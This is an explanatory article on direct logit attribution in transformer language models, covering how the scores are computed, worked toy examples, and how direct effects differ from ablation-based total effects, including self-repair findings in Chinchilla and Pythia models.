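# Direct logit attribution in transformers: what it measures and what it cannot show about causes

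## How direct logit attribution is computed

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a technique for studying transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and internal values. Given a prompt and a candidate next word, DLA measures how much each part's own output directly raises or lowers the candidate's final score. The calculation requires only one ordinary run of the model, so it takes little compute to sort through the model's attention heads. Even a small model can have more than a thousand of them.

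### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. To do this, a transformer keeps a running vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, taken from a learned table. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream, and much of the later literature uses the same term.

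Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and these heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, uses them to combine vectors read from those positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It passes the stream through a wide row of neurons with a nonlinear activation function and projects the result back.

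Here, a component is anything that adds a vector to the residual stream: the embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Attention is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the outputs, so a single head can count as a separate component.

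After the last layer, the final normalization rescales the stream. The simpler form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared entry, written ρ below) and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned bias at the end. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the normalized stream. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller introduction.

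### Splitting a logit into terms

Every layer adds to the stream, so the final stream at a position is the sum of the component outputs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes this additive structure as the key property behind attribution. A dot product distributes over a sum, so without normalization a logit would split directly into one term per component. Normalization prevents this direct split because ρ depends on all the components together.

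The usual remedy is to record ρ during the run and then treat it as a constant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Hydra Effect* for a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, and they point out that each layer's effect on the logits is then linear. LayerNorm adds little difficulty. Subtracting the mean is linear, as Elhage and colleagues observe, so an analyst can fold it into the neighbouring weights, and the bias adds a constant that belongs to no component. Only the division by the vector's size varies from prompt to prompt.

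For components c₁ to cₙ, and a token A whose unembedding vector, multiplied entry by entry by the gain, is u(A), the result is:

logit(A) = u(A)·c₁/ρ + u(A)·c₂/ρ + … + u(A)·cₙ/ρ

Each term is one component's DLA score for that token. The formula needs a linear final step, which not every model has. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison because both apply a nonlinear cap after the unembedding. In such models, the split holds only for the values before the cap.

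Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so no probability changes. If attribution used raw logits, a component that raised them all equally would get a high score without affecting the prediction. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by centring the logits, which means subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary from each one.

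The more common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token A minus that of a chosen wrong token B. It equals the difference in log-probability because softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes. It also corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, u(A) − u(B), called the readout direction. Another reason to prefer it, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), is that most effects of interventions add up in logit space, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

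The choice of wrong token determines what the attribution measures. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", He and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" above "insect" by 20.37. A component that promoted all nouns would raise both scores about equally, so its contribution to this difference would be close to zero, even if it did a lot to make a noun the likely continuation.

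### A worked example

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream with three dimensions and reads the prompt "The capital of France is". The two candidate tokens that matter, Paris and Rome, have unembedding vectors (2, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1). All gains equal 1, so the readout direction for Paris over Rome is (2, −1, 0). Four components write to the stream at the last position, in this order: the embedding, an early attention head, an MLP layer and a late attention head.

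Their outputs add up to (5, 1, 1). The squares of the entries average 27/3 = 9, so ρ is 3. The logit for Paris is (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4 and the logit for Rome is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1. The logit difference of 3 makes Paris about 20 times as probable as Rome.

To score the early head, take the dot product of its output (3, 0, 1) with the readout direction, which is 6, and divide by 3. The score is 2. The same steps give the rest:

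| Component | Output | Share of Paris logit | Share of Rome logit | DLA score (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2, 0) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Early head | (3, 0, 1) | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.33 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Late head | (2, −2, 0) | 0.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| Sum | (5, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The embedding raises both cities equally and drops out of the difference. The late head owes most of its score to lowering Rome.

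The arithmetic is the same in a real model, but with more terms. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn invented labels from examples in the prompt. They derived this decomposition for models with RMSNorm. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, the terms added up to the model's actual log-probability difference with a mean error of 0.045 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). On prompts with twelve examples, the difference averaged 0.68 nats in favour of the right label. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLP layers reduced the difference by 0.11.

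A head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, so its score splits into one number per source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these numbers over two spans of the input to compare how much each span contributes. An MLP layer's score likewise splits into one number per neuron.

Holding ρ constant is a convention, and it affects the result. Removing the late head's vector from the toy sum leaves (3, 3, 1). With ρ held at 3, the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, a loss of 2, which matches the table. With ρ recomputed for the shorter vector (2.52), the difference falls only to 1.19, a loss of 1.81. Normalizing each component by its own size would also be wrong, since it would give the early head 3.29 instead of 2. The formulas in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) apply LayerNorm to each component's output, and their terms sum to the logit only if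 that LayerNorm uses the scale of the full stream.

*READ* (2026), which studies a video model built on the selective scan instead of attention, raises a related objection. If a fifth component in the toy model wrote (5, 1, 1), a copy of everything already in the stream, the stream and ρ would both double and no logit would change. DLA would still credit the new component with 1.5 of the 3 points. This credit comes from the part of the readout direction that lies along the stream, which was 32 to 44% of the whole in *READ*'s measurements. DLA scores therefore account for the logit's value, which is a different quantity from its sensitivity to a small change.

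### The logit lens and the origin of the method

The logit lens, an older technique that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same unembedding to the accumulated residual stream partway through the model instead. It puts the stream through the final normalization and then the unembedding, which gives the logits that the model would produce if it stopped there.

In the toy model, the lens gives a Paris-over-Rome difference of 0 after the embedding, 2.27 after the early head, 1.19 after the MLP layer and 3 at the end. The corresponding DLA scores are 0, 2, −1 and 2. The steps between lens readings are close to these scores but don't match them, because each reading uses the size of the stream at that point, while DLA uses the final size throughout. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the lens as a way to locate where an answer becomes visible and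 DLA as a way to identify the components that write it.

The step from the logit lens to direct logit attribution goes back to Elhage and colleagues. They describe their approach as close to the logit lens, but they argue that the residual stream is only a sum of the outputs of heads and neurons, and so is not the basic object to study. They consider it natural to multiply out the weights and see how each part of the sum connects to the logits. For an induction head (a head that searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next), they multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its "logit effect", which they displayed on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP layers, and the main derivation left out layer normalization.

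### Ablation and patching

Direct logit attribution reads values from a run without changing anything. Researchers compare it with intervention methods, which overwrite an internal value, let the model finish running, and compare the outputs. Throughout this report, an effect is the original output value minus the altered one, so a positive effect means that the component helped the chosen token.

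Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. The simplest version, zero ablation, uses a vector of zeros, but zero is an arbitrary point and can leave the later layers with a residual stream unlike any they received during training.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, keeps what is constant, such as generic grammar processing. The choice of prompts can change the result. When Gao and Gao replaced the output of every head outside their proposed circuit with its mean over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads. When they used means from closely matched prompts, the test could distinguish the two.

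Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The inserted vector is one the model really produces, but a single draw is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts. The outcome of an ablation depends on the replacement value, output metric and reference distribution, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

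Activation patching also inserts a value from another run, but the researcher chooses that run's prompt to create a specific contrast. For example, one could run the toy model on "The capital of Italy is", save the early head's output, and insert it into the run about France. If the answer moves toward Rome, the head's output carries information about the country.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes path patching as running the model on both inputs, then running it again with a mixture of saved values that isolates one path. For instance, the late head might receive the early head's output from the Italian prompt, while the MLP layer and the unembedding still receive its output from the French prompt.

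Ablating a component also captures its effect on later components, which its score in the table leaves out. The early head and the late head both score 2. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the late head, so removing it changes the result by about 2. The MLP layer and the late head both take the early head's output as part of their input, so removing the early head would also change the vectors they write. The embedding scores 0, even though every other component's output depends on it.

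Leaving normalization aside, Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits into two terms. The first is U·a, where U is the unembedding matrix and a is a head's output. The second is U·R(a), where R stands for all the computation after the head. DLA computes only the first term. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes this as "skipping further computation of downstream components". A large score therefore does not by itself settle whether the component matters to the prediction.

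## When the direct effect and the total effect differ

A researcher can test how much a component matters by removing it and measuring the change in the logits. The later components can either keep their outputs from the original run or recompute them from the changed residual stream. The results can differ in size or sign, and a DLA score corresponds only to the removal that keeps the later outputs fixed.

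### Definitions of the three effects

Both removals are interventions in the sense used in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Interventions are written with the do-operator, where do(C = c′) sets the variable C to the value c′, whatever value its inputs would have given it. McGrath and colleagues apply this notation to transformers by treating the network's computation as a causal graph, with an arrow from each component to everything that reads its output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a network can process the same prompt under any intervention, so researchers can compute the intervention's effects directly. Medical researchers can't do this with a drug, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without it.

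Let C be the output of one component, c its value in the original run and c′ the replacement. Let M be the outputs of all later components, m their original values, and m′ the values that they take when C changes to c′ and they respond. Let Y be the logit difference. With every effect stated as original minus altered, the definitions are:

- Total effect = Y(original run) − Y(do(C = c′))
- Direct effect = Y(original run) − Y(do(C = c′, M = m))
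- Indirect effect = Y(original run) − Y(do(C = c, M = m′))

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives these definitions for causal models in general, with the opposite sign. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, one would give patients the drug but hold their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give them as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

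The same steps apply to the toy transformer from the previous section. Its logit for Paris is 3 higher than its logit for Rome, the readout direction is (2, −1, 0) and the scale ρ is 3. The early head writes (3, 0, 1). If we replace that vector with zeros and keep all other outputs the same, the stream becomes (2, 1, 0) and the logit difference falls from 3 to (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so the direct effect is 2.

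The total effect also depends on how the later components respond. Suppose that without the early head's output, the MLP layer would write nothing instead of (−1, 1, 0), and the late head would write (0.5, −0.5, 0) instead of (2, −2, 0). The stream would then be (1.5, 1.5, 0) and the logit difference 0.5, so the total effect is 2.5. To measure the indirect effect, we restore the early head's vector but leave the two later components at their changed values. The logit difference is then 2.5, which is 0.5 below the original, so the indirect effect is 0.5.

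### Why a DLA score is a direct effect

The equality between DLA and the direct effect takes only a few lines to prove. Let r be the readout direction, Σm the sum of the later components' outputs, and k the sum of everything in the final stream that the component cannot influence, such as the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. With ρ frozen at its original value:

Y(original run) = r·(k + c + Σm)/ρ

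Y(do(C = c′, M = m)) = r·(k + c′ + Σm)/ρ

Direct effect = r·(c − c′)/ρ

Zero ablation sets c′ to zero, which leaves r·c/ρ, the component's DLA score. Because k and Σm cancel, the direct effect is the same whatever values the later components are held at. Pearl notes that this is true of linear systems in general, while in nonlinear systems the direct effect depends on the values chosen.

McGrath and colleagues derive the same result layer by layer. Their sum of layer outputs leaves out the embedding, but this doesn't change the result because the embedding cancels. They subtract the original value from the altered one, so in their equations the direct effect of zero ablation is minus the component's score, although they state that the two are equal. Subtracting the altered value from the original makes them equal, and a positive number then always means that the component raised the chosen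 token's logit.

The proof depends on keeping the scale ρ frozen. Recomputing ρ for the stream (2, 1, 0) gives 1.29 instead of 3, which shrinks the early head's direct effect from 2 to 0.68. The toy model exaggerates the problem because it has only four components, but the final normalization in a real model also responds to an ablation, so McGrath and colleagues are right to say that DLA "approximates" the direct effect.

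Under a frozen scale, the total effect also splits exactly:

Total effect = r·(c − c′)/ρ + r·(Σm − Σm′)/ρ = direct effect + indirect effect

The split into direct and indirect effects holds however nonlinear the later layers are, because it requires only that their outputs enter the final stream as a sum. The indirect effect is the sum of the changes in the later components' DLA scores. In the toy model, the MLP layer's score goes from −1 to 0 and the late head's from 2 to 0.5. Subtracting each new score from the old one gives −1 and 1.5, which add up to the indirect effect of 0.5.

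In other causal systems, direct and indirect effects don't add up this way. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. If the patient is kept off aspirin, the drug does nothing, so its direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treatment cures the patient. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In linear systems, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

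Epidemiologists also use a version of the indirect effect that, added to the direct effect, always gives the total effect. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) defines it by keeping the exposure at its active value while the mediator changes. For a transformer, this means replacing the component's output first and then letting the later components respond. The indirect effect is then the total effect minus the direct effect, even if ρ varies.

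Self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3.

### Other meanings of the same words

Papers differ in what they call the "direct effect" and "indirect effect". McGrath and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect differs from Pearl's because it takes the mediators' values from a run on the alternative prompt. Suppose a researcher inserts the early head's output from "The capital of Italy is" into the run about France, and this lowers the head's own score from 2 to −1. The later components respond, and their combined score drops from 1 to 0.5. The direct effect is 3, the indirect effect 0.5 and the total effect 3.5. In the full run about Italy, however, the later components also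 receive changed inputs from every other part of the model, and their combined score might be −2. McGrath and colleagues' formula would then give an indirect effect of 3, and adding it to the direct effect would give 6 rather than 3.5.

A larger difference is that Vig and colleagues, in their study of gender bias in GPT-2, treat an edit to the prompt as the cause and an individual neuron or attention head as a mediator. In their example, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raises the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the original prompt but give the mediator the value it would have after the edit. This is activation patching, and it measures the component's total effect as defined above.

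*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses "indirect effect" in the same way. A head can therefore have a DLA score of 2 and an "indirect effect" of 0.2 in one of these papers without contradiction. The direct effect in Vig and colleagues is also unrelated to DLA. It covers every effect of the edit that doesn't pass through the mediator. They found that their direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

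*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) uses path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly. It counts a path as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it passes through MLP layers. If a head writes 2 points toward the answer and an MLP layer then cancels 1.4 of them, this method gives 0.6, while DLA gives 2.

Wendler calls the term U·R(a) the indirect effect, but this term includes everything the later layers write in the original run. An indirect effect is a change between runs, so calculating it requires subtracting what the later layers write after the head's output has changed.

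### Five cases where the numbers are known

The direct and total effects can differ in several ways, which are easier to tell apart in examples small enough to check by hand. Each example below has one component and at most one later component that reads its output. Ablation replaces the first component's output with zeros, and the scale stays frozen. The numbers are contributions to the logit difference.

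| Case | Later component, original run | Later component, after ablation | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step writer | none | none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Erased writer | −1.4 | 0 | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Writer with a backup | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Driver of a later head | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversal of sign | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Nothing reads the last-step writer's output except the final normalization and the unembedding, so its removal costs exactly what it wrote.

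Suppose a component directly adds 2 to a token's logit, and a later MLP layer reads that component's output and writes −0.7 times the same amount, contributing −1.4. Removing the component also removes the MLP layer's −1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. A list of DLA scores would contain both the 2 and the −1.4, but it would not show that the second depends on the first.

In the case with a backup, a later head writes 1.8 when the first component's signal is missing and nothing when it is present. DLA gives the backup a score of 0, and ablating the backup alone changes nothing. A researcher would find the backup only after removing the first component.

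McGrath and colleagues describe both erasure and backup with the equation y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x is the earlier component's output, f is the later component's output, and y is their sum. Normally x equals u. In perfect erasure, f is −x, so y is 0 with or without the earlier component. In perfect backup, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when the earlier component is removed, so y is u either way. The earlier component's total effect is zero in both cases, although in the normal run its contribution is cancelled under erasure and makes up the whole output under backup. To distinguish the two, one has to look at what the later component does in each run.

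Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, a kind of case philosophers have argued about for decades. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have. It seems natural to say Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. Similarly, the score of 2 is the better description of how the model reached its answer in this run, while 0.2 is the better prediction of what would happen without the component.

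The closest parallel to erasure is an example that Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Survival depends on ducking and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the boulder causes both the danger and the ducking that avoids it. Similarly, if a head in a transformer changes an MLP layer's output and that layer changes the logits, removing the head may still leave the logits unchanged.

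The driver of a later head writes (0, 0, 3), which is at right angles to the readout direction (2, −1, 0), so its DLA score is zero. The later head reads the third entry and writes (4, −1, 0), which is worth (8 + 1)/3 = 3 points. Removing the driver removes all 3 points. Rushing and Nanda distinguish two ways a component can help. It can directly raise the correct token's logit, or it can produce an intermediate result for later components to use. DLA measures only the first kind of help.

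In the sign-reversal case, the component's output slightly favors the wrong token, but it also carries information that leads a later head to write 2 points toward the right one. Ranking components by DLA score would place it among those that oppose the answer, although its total effect supports the answer. Pearl cites a medical case with the same structure, in which a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk. The pill's direct and indirect effects therefore have opposite signs. Multiplying every number in the toy case by −1 gives a component with a positive DLA score and a harmful total effect.

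Neither the direct effect nor the total effect bounds the other or determines its sign. McGrath and colleagues had expected the effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its DLA score, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers. Such damage does occur, and Rushing and Nanda call it "downstream breakage" when the component's own contribution was positive. But the argument fails when later components erase the output or compensate for its loss. Even if the two effects are equal, later components may still use the output, because the changes in their contributions could cancel exactly.

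Comparing the direct effect with the total effect is more informative than looking at either alone. A total effect of 0.6 could come from a component that writes 2 toward the answer and has most of it erased by later components, or from one that writes nothing toward the answer but causes a later head to contribute 0.6. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls the first case calibration and the second mediation. It warns that they look identical in ordinary component patching and recommends path patching to separate them. A DLA score is a quick first indication, since it would be 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

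Measuring both the direct and total effects of each component can still miss a cause. Suppose two early heads both write (0, 0, 3), and the later head writes its 3 points as long as the third entry is at least 3. Each early head has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 0, but removing both eliminates the later head's 3 points. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that methods that ablate one component at a time will systematically miss it. It is unclear how often this happens. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed example in a large language model, and noted that the effects of similar components usually add together, so each one can still be detected.

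### Earlier positions and the last block

For most of the vectors that a transformer computes, the direct effect on the next token is exactly zero. The model calculates the logits at the final position from the residual stream at that position alone, and a vector written at an earlier position is not a term in that sum. If every later output stays fixed, changing the vector does not change the logits, even if ρ is recomputed, because ρ also depends only on the final position. McGrath and colleagues observe that such a vector can affect the answer only through a later attention head.

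GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers of 12 heads. On a prompt of 15 tokens, its heads write 2,160 vectors, one per head and position. Only the 144 at the last position can have a direct effect on the next token. The other 2,016 have a direct effect of zero, however much the answer depends on them. In "The capital of France is", a component at the position of "France" might retrieve the name of the capital, and its total effect could then be the model's entire preference for Paris.

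Splitting a head's score by source token does not credit the components that wrote the information the head reads. The split may show that most of the late head's output came from the position of "France", but the whole score is still assigned to the late head.

A component's direct and total effects have fewer ways to differ near the end of the network, because fewer later components remain for it to affect. Heads in the same layer take the same input, so one head's output cannot affect another's. In the usual design, where each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, only one MLP layer comes after the heads in the last block. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after that MLP layer, so its neurons' direct and total effects are equal if the normalization scale stays frozen.

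Some models, such as the Pythia family of open language models, run the attention and MLP layers of each block in parallel, so that both read the same stream. Rushing and Nanda point out that in the last block of such a model, only the normalization can respond to a head's output. Any remaining gap between the head's direct effect and its total effect must therefore come from the change in ρ. This makes a high score in the last block a much better guide to the effect of ablating the head than the same score in the middle of the network.

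### What the component is compared with

All the effects so far depend on c′, the value that replaces the component's output. DLA corresponds to c′ = 0, so it counts a head's whole output, including any part that is the same on every prompt.

Consider three heads that all score 2 for Paris over Rome on "The capital of France is". The first writes the same vector on every input. The second scores 2 on every question about a capital, whichever the country, and averages 0.2 on ordinary text. The third responds to the country: it scores 2 for France and −2 for Italy, and averages 0 both on ordinary text and on a balanced set of questions about capitals. Their direct effects under four baselines are:

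| Head | Zero (DLA) | Mean over ordinary text | Mean over questions about capitals | Prompt about Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital question | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Country | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

DLA gives the three heads equal scores. Replacing their outputs with those from the prompt about Italy shows an effect only for the head that responds to the country, and doubles that effect because the replacement vector favours Rome. The two averages give different results for the head that responds to questions about capitals, because its output is constant within one reference set and unusual in the other.

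No baseline is correct for every purpose. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because it gave noisy results and because later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Their task was to name the recipient in sentences about two people. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, the model should answer "Mary". Averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that a narrow contrast, such as patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, can locate components that distinguish the two people but not components that recognise political leaders in general.

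The direct effect relative to a baseline c′ is r·(c − c′)/ρ, so one can change the baseline by subtracting the baseline's score from the component's score, without ablating anything. Because the formula is linear in c′, replacing the output with an average gives the same direct effect as replacing it with many sampled outputs and averaging the results.

This is not true of total effects, because later components can respond very differently to an average than to any real output. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a combination the model never produces.

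McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, treat the baseline's score as close to zero when the replacement comes from an unrelated prompt. This assumption is reasonable for a head that promotes a particular answer on particular prompts, but it fails for the constant head, whose score on an unrelated prompt would still be 2.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) avoids the problem by attributing the difference between two conditions. Its prompts contain the symbols B and C in different proportions, for example 50 of one and 150 of the other, and it measures how the proportion affects the model's preference between two answer words. It computes each head's average score in both conditions and subtracts one from the other, which removes any output that is the same in both.

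Whether to subtract a baseline depends on the question. A constant output that favours Paris contributes to the logit difference of 3 on this prompt, so an account of that number should include it, but it does not help explain why the model answers Paris for France and Rome for Italy.

### From accounting to prediction

A DLA score measures exactly how much a component wrote along the readout direction in one run, at the scale that the final normalization applied. Erasure and backup don't make the score wrong. The component whose output was erased did write 2 points toward the answer, and the MLP layer did write 1.4 points against it.

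Li and colleagues write the logit difference after an ablation as the original logit difference, minus the scores of the ablated heads, plus a residual. This equation is true by definition, since the residual is whatever makes the two sides match. Using the scores to predict how much of the contrast between their two conditions an ablation will remove requires assuming that the residual is the same in both. If it is, the prediction is exact. Otherwise, the prediction is off by the difference between the two residuals.

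The additive structure of the residual stream does not guarantee that the direct effect is close to the total effect. With the normalisation scale frozen, the error is the direct effect minus the total effect, which is 0, 1.4, 1.8, −3 and −2 in the five toy cases. DLA alone can therefore support the claim "This head wrote 2 of the 3 points in favour of Paris", but the claim "Without this head, the lead would be 1 point" also needs evidence about how the later components respond.

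## Direct and total effects measured across whole models

Researchers measure how far direct and total effects differ in trained language models by ablating many components on many prompts and comparing each result with the component's DLA score. In the middle and later layers, the total effect is often much smaller than the direct effect because later computation makes up for part of the removed contribution. This self-repair varies so much in size between heads and between tokens that no single correction factor converts one measure into the other.

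### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention and MLP layer in their 32-block Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. For example, the model should complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". On each prompt, they tracked the centred logit of the model's top-ranked token.

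The researchers recorded each layer's direct logit attribution (DLA) score at the last token position, then resample-ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 alternative prompts. Averaged over those prompts, the layer's DLA score after ablation was close to zero. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the original DLA score, and outside the late layers the drop in the logit was only weakly correlated with that score.

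The mismatch between direct and total effects depends on depth. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so a ranking by DLA score would place them near the bottom even though the prediction depends on them. In very late layers, only the direct effect was sizable. Self-repair was strongest in the layers between.

To trace the missing loss, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer, ran the rest of the model, and recomputed the DLA score of every later layer. They called the sum of the changes in these scores the compensatory effect. It equals the indirect effect with its sign reversed, as long as the normalization scale stays frozen.

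For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting the compensatory effect from the layer's direct effect on each prompt. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, and it would be just as high if later layers always restored a tenth of the loss. How much they restored is measured by the line's slope, which was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so ablating those layers still lowered the logit on average. For the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, McGrath and colleagues estimate that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

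### More support and less suppression

The 70% combines two kinds of change. In the sample runs that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer contributed more toward the answer after the ablation than before. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20's contribution rose substantially, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They concede that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head grows and the replacement is incomplete.

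The late MLP layers responded differently. In the unaltered run, many of them lowered the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that had promoted this token was ablated. The MLP scores kept the same pattern across layers but shrank, as expected if these layers write a partial negative of what they read. This matches the toy case of the erased writer, whereas the Hydra effect matches that of the writer with a backup.

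The balance between the two changes depends on which layer is ablated. In the earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for much more of the compensation. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed the token less, so the 92% figure mainly reflects this reduced erasure.

These results come from one model and one kind of prompt, and they treat each attention layer as a single unit, even though its heads can have opposite effects. The experiment also measured only each layer's contribution to the answer token's logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that the layer that compensates for an ablated one might also replace information that other layers need, and that testing this would require ablating several layers at once.

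### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is removed and when the text is not a set of factual prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. They resample-ablated one head at a time and measured the centred logit of the actual next token.

For many heads, removing the head lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over all tokens. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where only the final normalization can respond to the removal because Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, two smaller Pythia models and Llama-7B, although they used fewer tokens for Llama.

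A head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where the head contributes little. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by the head's direct effect and kept the top 2%, about 20,000 out of a million. On these tokens, many later-layer heads in all the models showed self-repair. The selection favours tokens where the head agrees with much of the rest of the stream, and Rushing and Nanda expect the normalization to compensate more on those tokens. Their averages are therefore not estimates for a typical token.

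The variation between tokens is as important as the averages. For four heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted the direct effect against the change in the logit when the head was ablated, using 5,000 tokens per head. Two of the heads showed clear self-repair on average, but the points were widely scattered. Later computation restored almost nothing on some tokens, while on others it restored more than the head had contributed, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head.

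The other two heads showed no clear correlation between the two measures. This is unsurprising for a head with little direct effect on the next-token prediction. But head 14 in layer 20 had sizeable direct effects, which still did not predict the effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later computation may compensate almost completely for its loss.

They conclude that a rule such as "later computation repairs 70% of every late head's direct effect" is false. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured for middle layers is an average, so multiplying a head's DLA score by 0.3 would not give a usable estimate of its total effect on a particular prompt.

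Even so, Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a circuit. A few components are usually much more important than the rest, so they should still rank near the top even if their measured effects shrink by a large proportion. The risk is greater for borderline components, especially if later computation compensates for some of them much more than for others.

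### The neurons that do much of the repair

Splitting an MLP layer's score by neuron shows which neurons change after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda did this after ablating a head two blocks from the end of Pythia-160M. They selected the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most and, for each token, found the neuron that contributed most to the repair.

On most of these tokens, the neuron's direct effect on the correct token's logit was negative in the original run and less negative after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this change anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole usually had a positive direct effect on that logit, so a single score for the layer would have hidden the negative effects of individual neurons.

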